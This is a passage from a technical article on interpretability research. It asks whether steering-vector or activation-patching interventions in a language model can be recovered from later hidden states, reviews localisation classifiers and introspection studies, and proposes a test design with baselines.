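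The classifier reached 37.2% on the untrained model, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled its training labels. An intervention can therefore leave a detectable trace of its location even when the model has learned nothing. Rubin and colleagues conclude that localisation is weak evidence of a general ability to inspect internal computation. They also cite *Can LLMs Introspect?*, in which Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that models can solve some introspection tasks using cues in the input or generic anomaly detection.

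The classifier is a clear success for a linear readout, and it needs no unmodified run. But it only chooses among nine sentences, after a very strong intervention and with labelled examples of the same kind. That choice takes about three bits of information, whereas a steering vector has thousands of coordinates. In separate tests on randomly initialised networks, classifiers fell to chance when the researchers removed the sentence numbers from the text.

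### An experiment that would test recovery directly

No published study appears to have estimated an unknown steering vector or patch from later states and reported the error of the estimate. The MAEM decoder names concepts when it is given the steering vector itself. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) gives a pseudo-inverse formula for mapping a direction from a later layer back to an earlier one, but uses it to choose where to inject a known direction. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's forward map in Gemma could be fitted in reverse, but they do not report doing so.

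A direct test could use an open model with 32 layers and intervene after layer 8. The researcher would add concept vectors, random vectors of the same length, and differences between natural states, as in activation patching. Strengths could range from 1% to 400% of a typical state's length. A recovery method would then estimate the intervention from the states at layer 9, 12, 16, 24 or 32. Recording the states in both 16-bit and 32-bit formats would show how much of the error comes from rounding.

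The first version of the test would include the unmodified run. It should compare a fitted inverse, a local inverse with a ridge penalty, and a search that repeatedly adjusts the intervention and reruns the model. The baseline guesses would be zero, the average intervention in the training data, and the rescaled later difference. The second version would withhold the unmodified run and the prompt. It would also include runs without any intervention, for which the right estimate is zero.

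The test must use new prompts, new vectors and some new types of intervention. Ridge estimates are linear combinations of the training targets, so an inverse fitted to 140 concept vectors in a model of width 4,096 could do well on similar concepts and still fail on almost anything else. A random vector has on average only 3.4% of its squared length inside a given 140-dimensional subspace, so the relative error in recovering it would typically be at least 98%.

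The researcher should also apply each estimated intervention to the unmodified run and compare the resulting later state with the observed one. Together, the two errors show why a recovery failed:

| Error in the intervention | Error in the later state | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The method recovered the intervention |
| High | Low | Different interventions leave nearly the same state |
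| High | High | The method failed, and a better one might succeed |

Where the second pattern occurs, a more powerful decoder would help only if it also had states from other layers or positions, or prior knowledge of which interventions are likely. Attention may have copied some of the missing information to later positions, and repeating the test with the states at all of those positions would show how much.
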